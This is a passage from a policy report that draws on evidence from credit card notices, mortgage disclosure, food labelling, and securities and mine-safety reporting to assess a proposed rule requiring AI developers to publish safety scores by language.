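The notice raised the share of account holders paying close to the three-year amount by only 0.4 percentage points, from 5.3%. To estimate the most it could have saved, Agarwal and colleagues assumed that the additional people would otherwise have paid nothing, and so saved $24 each a year in interest. That averages about ten cents a year per account, on an average balance of $1,251. The national total is at most $57 million a year, and the fee limits saved about 200 times as much.

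Agarwal and colleagues found no sign that limits on fees raised interest rates or made credit harder to get, though bankers had argued they would do both. However, they couldn't rule out that banks recovered up to 61% of the lost fees through higher interest.

Many banks put the notice only on the full monthly statement, which online customers had to open as a PDF and rarely did, so the comparison with the fee limits was somewhat unfair. But even if ten times as many people had responded, the notice would have saved less than a twentieth as much as the fee limits. The payday message was easier to act on because customers were handed it and it made one comparison, in dollars. The credit card notice came every month, among other figures, to people who often had no spare money to pay more.

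For AI models, the equivalent of a fee limit would be a maximum unsafe response rate. The credit card result is a good argument for setting one where regulators can, but a developer can't set its model's unsafe response rate in Telugu the way a bank sets its late fee. A regulator using a poor automated judge might also misjudge that rate by several percentage points. The law would need to limit over-refusal as well.

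### Mortgage data by neighbourhood and race

Congress wrote the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act of 1975 mainly for people other than prospective borrowers. Community groups had accused banks of redlining, or refusing to lend in certain neighbourhoods, often those where Black people lived. They had searched property records by hand to prove it. The Act required lenders to report where they lent but did not require them to lend any particular amount in any area. A reporting rule for AI would work in much the same way, with developers reporting safety results by language instead of loans by neighbourhood.

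The early reports were hard to use because lenders kept them on paper at a branch in each city and could charge for copies. *The Home Mortgage Disclosure Act at Thirty-Five* (Fishbein and Essene, 2010) describes how Congress and regulators improved them over almost three decades. In 1980 Congress told a federal body to compile the data centrally. In 1989 Congress added each applicant's race, sex and income, and whether the lender had turned the application down. Regulators added the prices of more expensive loans in 2002.

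Reporters helped bring about the 1989 change. The year before, the *Atlanta Journal-Constitution* had found that lenders made loans five times as often in white middle-income areas as in Black areas with similar incomes. A follow-up showed that savings institutions rejected Black applicants twice as often as white ones. The newspaper needed a freedom of information request to get those figures, because lenders did not yet have to publish results by race. Journalists kept using the data for decades. IRE's *Investigate lending practices in your community*, a guide from an association of investigative reporters, offers members the files and suggests stories to look for in them.

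The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, published the first large analysis of the expanded data in 1991. Lenders had turned down minority applicants two to three times as often as white applicants with similar incomes. According to Fishbein and Essene, the findings shocked many people in the industry as much as they shocked outsiders, and many lenders reviewed their criteria and improved staff training. Like the chemical companies that had to add up their own pollution, the lenders seem to have learned from figures they had not looked at before.

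Community groups used the mortgage data to pressure individual banks. Under the Community Reinvestment Act of 1977, banks had to help meet the credit needs of the areas where they operated, and regulators could consider a bank's record when it applied to merge or expand. Groups cited the data to oppose these applications and to negotiate lending commitments. The Federal Reserve shook the industry in 1989 when it refused a merger request from Continental Illinois because the bank had not met its community obligations, according to Transparency Policy Project's *Disclosing Lending Practices to Reduce Discrimination*. Regulators refused few applications, but a bank in the middle of a merger had good reason to settle with its critics.

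In 1992 the Justice Department first sued a lender for a pattern of mortgage discrimination, though it had been able to for 24 years. It brought twelve more of these cases over the next five years. Once the data included some loan prices, regulators used them to decide which lenders to examine, and by 2009 they had referred more than 100 lenders to the Justice Department.

From 1993 to 1999, the number of home purchase loans rose by 91% for Black borrowers and 121% for Hispanic borrowers, compared with 34% for white borrowers. NCRC, a coalition of community groups, gives the disclosed data much of the credit for this growth, and says that the banks exposed either changed their practices or faced lawsuits. Fishbein and Essene are more cautious. Interest rates were low, the economy was growing, lenders had begun to automate their decisions, and the Community Reinvestment Act also encouraged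 such lending. Few studies have tried to separate the effect of disclosure from these other factors.

This history is evidence against the fear that disclosure lets lawmakers avoid harder choices. Congress imposed a lending obligation on banks only two years after the disclosure law, and it later expanded the disclosures several times. Congress may have imposed the obligation more because of the activists who had campaigned for both laws than because of the first reports, though.

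### What the mortgage data could prove

Whenever a figure was damaging, lenders gave the same reply, that the public data did not include applicants' credit scores, so a gap in rejection rates might reflect risk rather than discrimination. Fishbein and Essene compare the data to a thermometer, which measures an outcome without explaining it.

In 1992 the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston tried to explain why lenders rejected Black applicants more often than white applicants by adding the financial information that lenders used. After it allowed for differences in risk, Black applicants were still rejected 56% more often. Critics disputed the method, and later work with better data found a smaller gap. *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* (Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo, 2025) used confidential records and found that the risk factors in them explain all but 1 to 2 percentage points of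 the difference in rejections, which is most of it. Risk factors missing from those records explained at least part of the remainder.

So the public figures greatly overstate how much discrimination there is in individual lending decisions, at least in recent years. They still helped regulators decide where to look. *When Mortgage Data Can't Prove Discriminatory Lending* (Chernin, Oka and Oswald, 2025), an article by consultants, recommends reading individual loan files to confirm any sign of discrimination in the statistics. Federal examiners have compared the files of minority and white applicants since the early 1990s.

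As long as information stays private, firms can also fault outside analyses for leaving it out. When The Markup, a news organisation, reported racial gaps in mortgage decisions, the Mortgage Bankers Association objected that its analysis left out credit scores. National Mortgage News' *Report finds racial bias in mortgage AI decisioning, MBA fires back* notes that The Markup could not have included them, because they are not public. An AI developer could similarly blame a bad score on poor translation of prompts that nobody outside the company can read.

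US law treats a gap in loan rejection rates differently if creditworthiness explains it, but this kind of defence would be weaker for a gap in safety scores. A harmful answer in Bengali is harmful whether the cause is too little Bengali text or careless safety training. The developer needs to know the cause to fix the problem, but a hospital choosing a model mostly needs to know how often the model gives harmful answers.

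Measurement is the greater weakness of safety scores. A bank's records show whether it rejected a mortgage application, but someone has to judge whether an answer is unsafe. Outsiders can also recalculate the mortgage figures, because since 1990 lenders have had to report each application separately. To recalculate a table with one unsafe response rate per language, researchers would need the prompts and answers, which developers have good reason to keep private when they concern weapons. Confidential access for approved researchers, like the access Bhutta and colleagues had, would be a reasonable compromise.

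### False entries at Bank of America

A firm can also weaken a disclosure by leaving parts of it blank. US lenders must ask mortgage applicants for their race, ethnicity and sex, but applicants may decline to answer. If an applicant declines over the telephone, the loan officer records that the applicant did not provide the information. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Consent Order* (2023) against Bank of America describes hundreds of loan officers who recorded this without asking.

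Ten years earlier, in 2013, the bank's staff had found that about 13% of applications lacked the information, compared with about 10% at other large banks. They began to check each loan officer's rate every month, and by early 2016 the bank's overall rate had fallen to 6%. The bank then stopped checking, and the rate rose to 9% within a year and to 17% by the start of 2020.

A customer complaint in 2020 led the bank to investigate. It found 113 loan officers who had recorded a refusal on every application they took over three months. It later found roughly 290 more who had done the same for at least one three-month period since 2016. The bank paid a $12 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings. The Bureau did not accuse the bank of trying to hide discrimination, and the officers may simply have wanted to avoid asking awkward questions. But the false entries made it harder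 for anyone else to check for discrimination.

Fishbein and Essene report that race or ethnicity was missing from up to 28% of records nationally in 2002. The share fell to 16% by 2005, after regulators required lenders to ask for this information in telephone applications.

A modest share of missing entries can hide a large problem. Suppose a developer runs 1,000 harmful prompts in Hausa and marks 170 of the answers as unclear, the same 17% as at Bank of America. If 50 of the other 830 answers are harmful, the developer would report an unsafe response rate of 6%. The true rate for all 1,000 could be anywhere from 5% to 22%, depending on how many of the unclear answers are harmful. Publishing the number of unclear answers would alert readers to this range, but someone would have to read a sample of those answers to narrow it.

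An entry of "not tested" for a whole language also needs checking. Readers can at least see it, unlike answers that a developer has quietly dropped, but a developer could run a test, dislike the result and report the language as untested. An auditor with access to the testing logs could detect this.

Even close oversight did not fully solve the problem at Bank of America. In 2023 the bank asked loan officers to flag the calls where they had collected the information, and its auditors found that some had flagged calls where they never asked for it. The Bureau had planned to monitor the bank until at least November 2028, but ended the order in June 2025. National Mortgage News' *Bank of America exits CFPB monitoring three years early* links the decision to a broad rollback of settlements at the agency, which had also been cut back. A reporting rule for AI would also depend on a regulator whose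 budget and priorities can change.

### Who would use safety scores by language

Households take out a mortgage only a few times in a lifetime and have the paperwork in front of them when they do, whereas a chatbot user may ask twenty questions a day without ever having a natural occasion to compare developers. A safety table on a developer's website would probably reach users about as well as the credit card notice reached people who banked online.

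The nearest equivalent of the payday envelope would be a line in the chat window telling someone who writes in Hausa, for example, that the developer has not tested the model's safety in that language. This would be simple and well timed, but it would help only if the user could act on it. A payday borrower can respond by borrowing less, but a Hausa speaker who wants to double-check medical advice needs another good source in Hausa.

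So intermediaries would have to read the scores, much as analysts read company filings for investors. Relying on corporate buyers to do this assumes that they read system cards and would change supplier over a bad score. Download counts would be poor evidence of this. Contracts and tender documents would be better, because they show whether buyers ask for safety results in their customers' languages. A regulator could survey these documents before a rule takes effect and again two years later.

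Journalists and civil society groups could search the published results for languages in which a model is less safe, on behalf of people who will never see a system card. Community groups used the mortgage data from the start because they had demanded it and already suspected particular banks. They could also take their findings to a regulator that had the power to refuse a merger. A reporting rule alone would not give groups a similar decision to influence. Lawmakers could create one by requiring public bodies to check a model's scores in the languages of the people they serve before buying it. A group representing Swahili speakers could then challenge a specific purchase.

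## Food labels

Studies of loan forms mostly tested whether borrowers would read a number and act on it. Studies of food labels can also test whether manufacturers change their recipes, which nutrition researchers call reformulation. When a company cuts the sugar in a cereal to get a better label, everyone who eats the cereal gets less sugar, including people who never look at the box. A reporting rule would work similarly if developers made their models safer in Bengali because they had to publish the Bengali result, whether or not Bengali speakers saw it.

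*A Meta-Analysis of Food Labeling Effects on Consumer Diet Behaviors* (Shangguan, Afshin and colleagues, 2019) pooled 60 studies of labels on packages, menus and supermarket shelves in 11 countries. All the studies measured the effect of introducing a label, but many did not assign the labels at random.

| Outcome | Change with labels | 95% interval | Results pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calories people consumed | −6.6% | −8.8% to −4.4% | 31 |
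| Total fat people consumed | −10.6% | −17.7% to −3.5% | 13 |
| Vegetables people consumed | +13.5% | +2.4% to +24.6% | 5 |
| Sodium in products | −8.9% | −17.3% to −0.6% | 4 |
| Artificial trans fat in products | −64.3% | −91.1% to −37.5% | 3 |

The fall in trans fat is by far the largest effect, but it rests on only three results. Artificial trans fat, which raises the risk of heart disease, comes from partially hydrogenated oil, a vegetable oil processed until semi-solid. Labels had no significant effect on the calories, sugar, saturated fat or fibre in products, though few studies had measured these. In Tufts University's *Front and center* (2018), the senior author, Dariush Mozaffarian, points out that trans fat and sodium are both additives, which manufacturers may find easier to change than the fat or calories naturally in food. This explanation is based on only two ingredients, but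 later evidence from Chile and England fits it.

### Chile's warning labels

In June 2016 Chile began to require a warning on the front of any processed, packaged food with more than 22.5 grams of sugar or 350 kilocalories per 100 grams. Similar limits applied to sodium and saturated fat, and all the limits became stricter in 2018 and 2019. The government had announced the details a year ahead, so companies had time to change their recipes. More than 25 countries have since adopted compulsory food labels or started to. *Nutritional portrait of processed foods purchased in Québec (Canada), 2016–2022* (Perron, Corriveau and colleagues, 2025) gives January 2026 as the starting date for Canada's "high in" symbol.

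In *Equilibrium Effects of Food Labeling Policies*, Barahona, Otero and Otero (2023) studied the breakfast cereal purchases of 524,000 regular Walmart customers in Chile. Sales of cereals with a warning label fell by 26.4% relative to cereals without one, and the gap lasted until the data ended in 2018. A shopper who switches to an unlabelled cereal lowers sales of one group and raises sales of the other, so sales of labelled cereals probably fell by less than 26.4%.

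The warnings worked best when they surprised people. The researchers asked 1,500 people in Argentina to estimate the sugar and calories in each cereal without seeing the warnings. Their sugar estimates were fairly good, with a correlation of 0.76 with the true figures, but the correlation for calories was only 0.26. Labelled cereals that people had believed to be low in calories lost about 40% of their sales relative to unlabelled ones. Sales of cereals that people already thought were high in calories dipped, then recovered within about six months. By the same logic, a published safety score would matter most to a buyer who had assumed a model was as safe in Hindi as in English.

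Manufacturers also changed their recipes. Of the 55 cereals above the calorie limit in 2016, 13 had dropped below it by 2018. Nine of the 27 regulated cereals above the sugar limit also dropped below that limit. Barahona and colleagues used a model of the cereal market to estimate how much this mattered. If companies had changed nothing, the labels would have given consumers a benefit worth 1.1% of what they spent on cereal. When companies could change both prices and recipes, the benefit rose to 1.8%. About two fifths of the gain therefore came from the companies' response, which also reached people who ignored the labels. However, unlabelled cereals became about 5.5% more expensive relative to labelled ones.

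Companies had other reasons to reformulate besides the label, because Chile also banned schools from selling labelled foods and companies from advertising them to children under 14. Alé-Chilet and Moshary (2022), in *Beyond Consumer Switching*, studied the labels and the advertising limits together and also found that cereals clustered just below the cut-offs. Some manufacturers may have reformulated more to keep advertising to children than to avoid the warning label. A rule that only required AI developers to publish their scores would lack that additional incentive.

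The effects extend beyond cereal. Barahona, Otero and colleagues (2025), in *Food Labeling Policies*, found that Chilean consumers reduced their sugar intake by 9% and calorie intake by 6%. Clustering differed greatly between types of food, which fits the idea that some are more expensive to reformulate than others.

### Stopping just below the line

Of the 13 cereals that dropped below the calorie limit, eight stopped right at it. Of the nine that dropped below the sugar limit, six ended up between 20 and 22.5 grams. Whether this is a real improvement depends first on how much each product changed. Going from 30 grams of sugar to 22 cuts more than a quarter of the sugar, while going from 23 to 22 cuts only 4%, but shoppers see the same warning disappear in both cases. Interviews in Chile suggested that shoppers did not realise companies might be aiming for the cut-offs.

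In Chile, the sugar content of the average cereal, weighted by sales before the law, fell 11.5%, from 21.5 grams per 100 grams to 19.1. Because the weights stay fixed, this fall reflects new recipes, not shoppers switching brands. Calories fell by only 2.8%, from 384 kcal to 373. Calories are harder to reduce than sugar because whatever replaces the sugar usually has calories too.

The ingredients that manufacturers substitute also matter. Chicago Booth's *To Encourage Healthy Eating, Make It about Rebellion* reports that Alé-Chilet and Moshary considered reformulation "critical" to the fall in calories in the cereal people bought. It adds that some manufacturers had switched to artificial sweeteners, whose health effects are unclear. The equivalent side effect in a language model would be over-refusal, where the model refuses harmless requests.

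Clustering just under a limit is avoidance when a company gets there by changing how it measures the product. Chile left little room for this by setting its limits per 100 grams, while the U.S. limit for trans fat depended on serving size.

### Trans fat that counts as zero

*Food Labeling* (2003), a rule from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), required manufacturers to list trans fat on its own line from January 2006. But conventional foods with less than 0.5 grams of trans fat per serving must list the amount as zero, according to the FDA's *Small Entity Compliance Guide*. An FDA official told The Washington Times (2007) that the agency chose the 0.5-gram limit because smaller amounts are hard to measure.

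Suppose a biscuit contains 1.5 grams of trans fat per 100 grams. If the serving size is 40 grams, each serving has 0.6 grams of trans fat, which the manufacturer must declare. If the serving size is 30 grams, each serving has 0.45 grams, and the label shows 0. Someone who eats 120 grams gets 1.8 grams of trans fat in either case.

US manufacturers must base serving sizes on references published by regulators, but the rules allow some variation. *Serving Size and Nutrition Labelling* (Kliemann, Kraemer et al., 2018) reviews evidence that companies in several countries use this freedom to report lower figures. Brazil let manufacturers depart from the reference size by up to 30% and treated 0.2 grams of trans fat per serving as zero. In one survey of 2,327 Brazilian foods, half had ingredients containing trans fat, but only 18% of those foods declared any. The EU requires figures per 100 grams,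 so a smaller serving can't change them.

In *Trends in Trans Fatty Acids Reformulations of US Supermarket and Brand-Name Foods* (2013), Otite, Jacobson and colleagues followed 270 US products that declared at least 0.5 grams of trans fat per serving in 2007. By 2011 the average had fallen by 49%, from 1.9 grams to 0.9. Of the 178 products that had reduced their trans fat, 146 now listed 0 grams on the label, but half of those still contained partially hydrogenated oil. The researchers had three of these products tested and found an average of 0.3 grams of trans fat per serving. A food industry representative had told The Washington Times that products labelled zero probably contained far less than half a gram.

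Even so, going from 1.9 grams to 0.3 is a large improvement. Most of the clustering below the US limit reflected a real gain, though the label made it look larger. The results for products that stayed above the limit are less encouraging, since they averaged 1.9 grams in 2011, the same as all 270 products in 2007. Most companies that reformulated a product brought it below the limit.

Progress also slowed, with average trans fat falling by 30% in the first year, 12% over the next two years and 3% in the last. Manufacturers had brought all 18 potato products in the sample to half a gram or less by 2008, while popcorn fell only from 4.5 grams to 3.8 in four years. If developers responded to a reporting rule in the same way, they would quickly improve safety in the easy languages and then largely stop.

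The label does not account for all of these reductions. New York and Philadelphia were making restaurants stop using trans fat in the same years, and the health risks were in the news. Otite and colleagues also had no comparison group. On the other hand, their data started a year after the label became compulsory, so they missed any company that had already reformulated to prepare for it.

Clapp, Curtis and colleagues (2014) found in *Prevalence of Partially Hydrogenated Oils in US Packaged Foods, 2012* that 9% of 4,340 top-selling packaged foods still contained partially hydrogenated oil. The labels on 84% of these foods listed 0 grams of trans fat. The researchers concluded that labelling had not removed trans fat and supported the FDA's plan to restrict the oils, which the agency finalized in 2015. Denmark had limited trans fat directly in 2003, the year the FDA issued its labelling rule.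 According to *A Practical Perspective on Confronting the Obesity Epidemic* (2026), the World Health Organization now recommends either banning the oils or limiting trans fat to 2 grams per 100 grams of total fat. Manufacturers cannot avoid either restriction by reducing the serving size.

In the United States, as with mortgage data, disclosure did not stop the government from regulating later. It may have made regulation easier, since by 2012 at least half of the products in every food category were already made without the oils. But Denmark regulated without first waiting for labels to reduce their use.

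### Calorie counts on menus

Menu labels have had much smaller effects. Since April 2022, restaurants, cafés and takeaways in England with at least 250 employees have had to show the calories in each item. *Changes in out-of-home food purchasing following the introduction of England's calorie labelling* (Kalbus, Adams and colleagues, 2026) used purchase records from a panel of about 7,500 people in Great Britain. It compared all purchases in England with those from small outlets in Scotland and Wales, where the law did not apply.

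Kalbus and colleagues found no evidence that people bought fewer calories. They estimated a drop of 96 kcal per person per week, from about 2,350, but the 95% interval ran from 471 fewer to 280 more, which doesn't rule out a small benefit. Clarke, Pechey and colleagues (2025), in *Calorie (energy) labelling for changing selection and consumption of food or alcohol*, pooled 16 randomised studies and found that people choosing a 600 kcal meal picked 11 kcal (1.8%) less when they saw calorie counts. In England that would be about 42 kcal a week, far too little for Kalbus and colleagues to detect. The two results are compatible, and both suggest that the effect on customers is small.

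In Craswell's terms, customers' beliefs became more accurate after the calorie labelling law, but their behaviour did not change. Polden, Jones and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the association between the introduction of mandatory calorie labelling*, surveyed 6,578 people as they left restaurants and other outlets before and after the law. Afterwards, customers underestimated the calories in their meals by 61 kcal less than before, but they did not buy or eat fewer calories. Kalbus and Rinaldi (2025), in *Calorie labelling regulations in England*, cite a survey from late 2022 in which 26% of customers noticed the labels and 14% used them to choose.

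Restaurants responded a little. *Changes in energy content of menu items at out-of-home food outlets* (Essman, Burgoine and colleagues, 2025) compared online menus from 78 chains in September 2021 and September 2022 and found that the average item fell from 445 kcal to 436. The reduction came from chains dropping dishes that averaged 458 kcal and adding ones that averaged 434, while dishes that stayed on the menu did not change in calories. Burgers lost 103 kcal on average, but sandwiches gained 88. The study had no comparison group and did not weight dishes by sales. In workplace cafeterias, *The impact of the English calorie labelling policy on the energy content* (Luick, Bandy and colleagues, 2024) found that the options offered also became lower in calories over time, but Kalbus and Rinaldi report that the labels had no effect on what people bought.

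The English results are evidence against the idea that publishing a number will change a product even when hardly anyone uses the number. In Chile, companies had sales to lose. But two other differences also made change harder in England. A chef can't take most of the calories out of a burger without making it a different dish, and the English law set no calorie threshold for dishes to stay below. We can't tell from this comparison which of these differences mattered most.

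### Whether developers could reformulate a model

Manufacturers could remove trans fat because laboratories could measure it, other oils could replace it, and everyone knew what the limit was. Safety in a given language only partly meets these conditions.

Developers can measure safety well enough in widely spoken languages if they use enough prompts and check the automated judge. The FDA had trouble measuring small amounts of trans fat, so it called them zero. Developers should avoid doing the same with unsafe answers. If a developer finds no unsafe answers to 300 harmful prompts in Swahili, the true rate could still be about 1%, so the developer should report "under about 1%" and the number of prompts.

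The closest equivalent to a substitute oil is a training method that makes the model safer in a language without making it less useful. Anthropic's April 2026 results and Cohere's experiment with 900 prompts suggest that developers have such a method for widely spoken languages. For Hausa, extra safety training did little in Shen and colleagues' experiments, though newer models may respond better than the Llama 2 they used. But if the main obstacle is a shortage of text, lowering the unsafe response rate in Hausa would be more like cutting the calories in a burger than removing the trans fat from a biscuit, because the developer would have to rebuild much of the product.

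Barahona and colleagues add that labels work better when consumers care about health and companies can reformulate products without changing the taste much. Corporate buyers would have to respond as Chilean shoppers did, by switching developers when a score was bad. A developer would lose little business over a bad score in a language with few corporate buyers, just as a restaurant in England loses little when its customers ignore the calorie counts.

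As for a visible line, the proposed rule has none, and neither does the calorie count on an English menu.

### A score, a pass mark or a warning

A regulator could set a limit on the unsafe response rate without banning any model, by requiring a warning wherever the rate exceeds it. Shoppers respond more to warnings than to graded labels. *Impact of color-coded and warning nutrition labelling schemes* (2021) found that traffic-light labels, which grade each nutrient by colour, multiplied the odds of choosing a healthier product by 1.5, while nutrient warnings multiplied them by 3.6. If half of shoppers would pick the healthier product without a label, 60% would pick it with traffic lights and 78% with warnings. Shangguan and colleagues had found no consistent difference between types of label, but they searched for studies in 2014, before Chile introduced its warnings.

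It is less certain how long the effect lasts. *The estimated impact of mandatory front-of-pack nutrition labelling policies on adult obesity* (2025), which models policies for England, assumes that warning labels would cut the calories people buy in packaged food by 12.9%, twice as much as traffic-light labels, and that the effect would never fade. The second assumption looks optimistic, since in Chile the effect faded within months for cereals that people already knew were high in calories.

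There is less evidence on how companies respond to each design. *Front-of-Package Nutrition Labeling and Its Impact on Food Industry Practices* (2023) found 39 suitable studies, 21 of them from Australia and New Zealand. In principle, a graded score rewards every improvement, while a pass mark rewards only passing. With a pass mark of 5%, a developer that cut its unsafe response rate in Bengali from 30% to 15% would get no credit, and a developer already at 4% would have no reason to improve further.

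The choice of cut-off also matters. Barahona and colleagues calculate that the best cut-off for informing shoppers is different from the best one for changing products. A stricter cut-off would give companies more reason to reformulate, reducing sugar intake by a further 38% and increasing the benefit to consumers by 20%. But a cut-off can be too strict, because a company that can't meet it has no reason to try. A single strict pass mark for every language might push developers to improve their Korean results and give up on Lao.

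Measurement error is a bigger problem for a pass mark than for a score. Suppose the pass mark is 5% and a developer tests each model once with 1,000 prompts and a perfect judge. A model with a true rate of 4.5% would fail about one time in five, and a model with a true rate of 6% would pass about one time in ten. If the judge were as poor as the imaginary Telugu judge, even a perfectly safe model would almost certainly fail.

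Publishing the score with its margin of error and reserving the warning for clear cases would avoid most of this. For example, a regulator could require a warning only when the whole 95% confidence interval is above 10%. A model that gave unsafe answers to 45 of 300 Bengali prompts (15%) would get a warning, because its interval runs from about 11% to 20%. A model that gave 33 unsafe answers (11%) would not, but buyers could still see its score.

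Untested languages should carry a warning too. In Chile a missing warning is informative because every manufacturer has to know how much sugar is in its cereal, but a missing warning for Hausa might only mean that nobody had tested the model in Hausa. If every language started with a warning and developers could remove it only by publishing an acceptable result, a company that expected a bad score in Hausa could not avoid the warning by skipping the test.

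## Company reports to investors

Disclosure is more likely to work in company reports than on a loan form or a menu, because professionals who read the reports can make money by spotting what others have missed, and the law punishes false figures. The US system was created after the stock market crash of 1929. The Securities Act of 1933 made companies describe new shares in a prospectus before selling them to the public. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 required companies listed on a stock exchange to publish regular financial reports and created the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to enforce the rules. A company may sell shares in a terrible business if it describes the business honestly, much as a reporting rule would let an AI developer publish a very poor safety score for Bengali.

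### Whether the laws of the 1930s helped investors

Thirty years later, hardly anyone had tested whether these laws worked. In *Public Regulation of the Securities Markets*, Stigler (1964) criticized an official study that recommended stricter rules for stockbrokers. The study relied mainly on four hand-picked cases of new firms that got into trouble when markets fell. He replied that anyone could find four more at any time. Supporters of a reporting rule could make the same mistake by relying on a few shocking answers in Zulu. Those answers show that a model can fail, but not that publishing its scores would make it safer.

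Stigler ran a simple test of the 1933 Act. He took large new issues of industrial shares from 1923–28, before the SEC existed, and from 1949–55. He divided each share's change in price by the change in the whole market, so a share that rose 50% while the market doubled would score 75. These were his averages for ordinary shares:

| Years after issue | 1923–28 issues | 1949–55 issues |
|---|---|---|
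| 1 | 81.9 | 81.6 |
| 2 | 65.1 | 73.3 |
| 3 | 56.2 | 72.6 |
| 4 | 52.8 | 71.9 |
| 5 | 58.5 | 69.6 |

In both periods, buyers lost nearly a fifth of their money relative to the market in the first year. Stigler thought the first year mattered most because after that investors could judge a company on its record. He attributed the gap in later years mainly to companies that sold shares in 1928, just before the Depression. He concluded that investors had gained little from the law.

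The legal scholar Joel Seligman, who defends the law, points out that Stigler's data contained errors. When two critics, Irwin Friend and Edward Herman, corrected the errors, the later issues did better than the earlier ones in all five years. With Stigler's own corrections, they did better in four. Some of these differences were too small to be statistically significant.

The critics also disagreed with Stigler about risk. The standard deviation of the first-year scores fell from 43.7 to 23.9, so new shares had become much more predictable. Stigler suspected this was because the SEC had kept young companies out of the market. Companies less than three years old made 38 of 53 new issues in 1923–27, but only 6 of 26 in 1949–54. Friend and Herman replied that better information should reduce surprises and make buyers wary of risky companies. Both explanations fit the figures, and we can't tell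 which is right by comparing periods separated by the Depression and a world war.

In 1973 the economist George Benston tested the 1934 Act by comparing companies that had already published their sales with companies that had not. The Act should have mattered more to the second group, but he found no measurable effect on share prices. *The Information Content of Corporate Earnings* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2020), however, reports from newer data that the Act made companies' earnings figures more informative to investors. It also quotes the US President's 2003 economic report, which called the benefits of SEC disclosure "a subject of debate".

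### The 1964 amendments

Congress created a better test in 1964, when it extended the 1934 rules to large companies whose shares traded "over the counter" (through dealers instead of on an exchange). At first the amendments covered companies with more than $1 million in assets and at least 750 shareholders. These companies had to publish regular financial reports, give shareholders information before votes, and disclose the shares that insiders held and traded.

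In *Mandated Disclosure, Stock Returns, and the 1964 Securities Acts Amendments*, Greenstone, Oyer and Vissing-Jorgensen (2006) compared the newly covered companies with companies on the main exchanges, which had followed the rules for thirty years. They matched each newly covered company with listed companies of similar size and similar share price relative to book value, and adjusted for other factors known to affect returns. The remaining difference in returns is the abnormal return. If a newly covered share rose by 10% and its matches rose by 6.5%, the abnormal return was 3.5%.

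The companies with the most new disclosure to make had an abnormal return of about 3.5% in the weeks around their announcements that they had begun to comply. From the first proposal of the law until it took effect, their abnormal return was between 11.5% and 22.1%, depending on the method. The 3.5% is easier to attribute to disclosure, because much else can happen to a company over the longer period. Either way, investors were willing to pay more for companies that had to disclose, which counts against Stigler and Benston.

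If disclosure raised the share price, these companies had a reason to disclose voluntarily, yet they had not. One plausible reason is that managers benefited from secrecy, even if shareholders did not. Greenstone and colleagues suggest that disclosure made managers focus more on shareholders' interests, though they can't tell how much of the gain came at insiders' expense. Another plausible reason is that a voluntary promise to keep publishing is hard to believe, because a company can stop when it has bad results to report. For example, a buyer who liked Anthropic's language table in April 2026 had no assurance that the company would publish another in September.

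The gains in 1964 went to the companies' shareholders. Hausa speakers who use a chatbot usually own no shares in its developer, so a rise in the developer's share price would not be evidence that disclosure had helped them.

The study was possible because the law applied to some companies thirty years later than to others. The EU's rule on moderation reports did not allow a similar comparison. Lawmakers could allow one in a reporting rule for AI by phasing in the required languages in random order. If models improved faster in the languages that came first, disclosure would be the likely reason.

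### How a few readers can move a price

Even professional investors seldom open these documents on EDGAR, the SEC's public database. *The Use of EDGAR Filings by Investors* (Loughran and McDonald, 2017) examined the database's records from 2003 to 2012. Investors requested the average listed company's annual report only 28.4 times immediately after the company filed it. They requested reports from companies without publicly traded shares only slightly less often. Some investors get the same reports through paid services such as Bloomberg, so the true readership is higher, but still tiny compared with the number of shareholders.

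A few readers can be enough to move a share's price, though. Suppose a share trades at $50, and an analyst reads in the annual report that the company is about to lose its largest customer. She decides the share is worth $40. Her fund sells its shares, then borrows more and sells those too, planning to buy them back later at a lower price. The selling pushes the price down, and the fund has a reason to keep selling until the price is close to $40. Someone who buys a share the following week without reading the report pays the lower price. If the fund sold 100,000 borrowed shares at an average of $45 and bought them back at $40, it made $500,000 before costs, which can pay analysts to read many more reports.

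Investors can be slow to absorb what companies report. *Are Investors Inattentive to SEC-Mandated Corporate Reports?*, a summary from the US economics research organisation NBER, describes a study of how companies change the wording of their reports from year to year. More than 86% of the changes were negative in tone, and such changes predicted later share returns, so investors had evidently not taken in all the bad news when the reports came out.

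Safety scores have no equivalent of a share price. A bank that reads a poor safety score for Bengali can protect its own customers by choosing another supplier, but that doesn't make a Bengali speaker who uses the model at home any safer. The bank also can't earn $500,000 by being the first to notice the score. Annual reports can work even if few people read them, but a small readership would be a bigger problem for system cards.

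### Mine safety records in financial reports

The closest evidence that republishing safety figures can change safety comes from American mines. In April 2010, an explosion at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. That July, Congress included a section on mine safety in the Dodd-Frank Act, a financial reform law. The section requires mine owners that report to the SEC to list injuries and safety citations in their annual and quarterly reports. A citation records a government inspector's finding that a mine has broken the rules. The company must also file a separate notice, called an 8-K, if an inspector issues an "imminent danger order" for an especially serious hazard.

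The Mine Safety and Health Administration, which inspects mines, already published all of this information on its website. Christensen, Floyd and colleagues (2017), in *The real effects of mandated information on social responsibility in financial reports*, could therefore study the effect of repeating public information in financial reports. They compared mines whose owners reported to the SEC with mines whose owners did not. As in the credit card study, they used the mines outside the law to estimate what might have happened without it.

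According to Chicago Booth's *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?*, the additional reports to investors reduced citations at mines by about 11% and injuries by 13%, but also lowered productivity by 0.9%.

Citations could have fallen because inspectors became more lenient, and reported injuries could have fallen because companies hid some. Since the two measures have different weaknesses, it is reassuring that both fell by similar amounts. In a 2016 version of the study, Christensen and colleagues put both falls at about 11% but called the evidence on productivity only "suggestive", so the loss of productivity is less certain than the improvement in safety.

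The explosion at Upper Big Branch is harder to account for. The mine's owner, Massey Energy, was a listed company, and the disaster may have made other listed companies more careful even if they hadn't had to report to investors. Mines not owned by listed companies are a good comparison only if the disaster affected them equally.

Christensen and colleagues think the new reports worked by making investors more aware of safety. Investors may not have known about the agency's website, or may have found its data hard to interpret, whereas SEC filings are "effectively the billboards of the financial community". When a company reported an imminent danger order in an 8-K, mutual funds' ownership of the company fell more than twice as much as when the order appeared only on the agency's website. Socially responsible investment funds reacted especially strongly.

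Chicago Booth also reports that the median share price reaction was 1.4 percentage points worse when a citation appeared in an 8-K as well as on the website, a difference of $14 million for a company worth $1 billion. An earlier version of the study, *Can Securities Regulation Solve Social Problems?*, linked the disclosure of an imminent danger order to an average fall of only 0.39%. Both estimates are negative, but they differ enough that the size of the effect is less certain than its direction.

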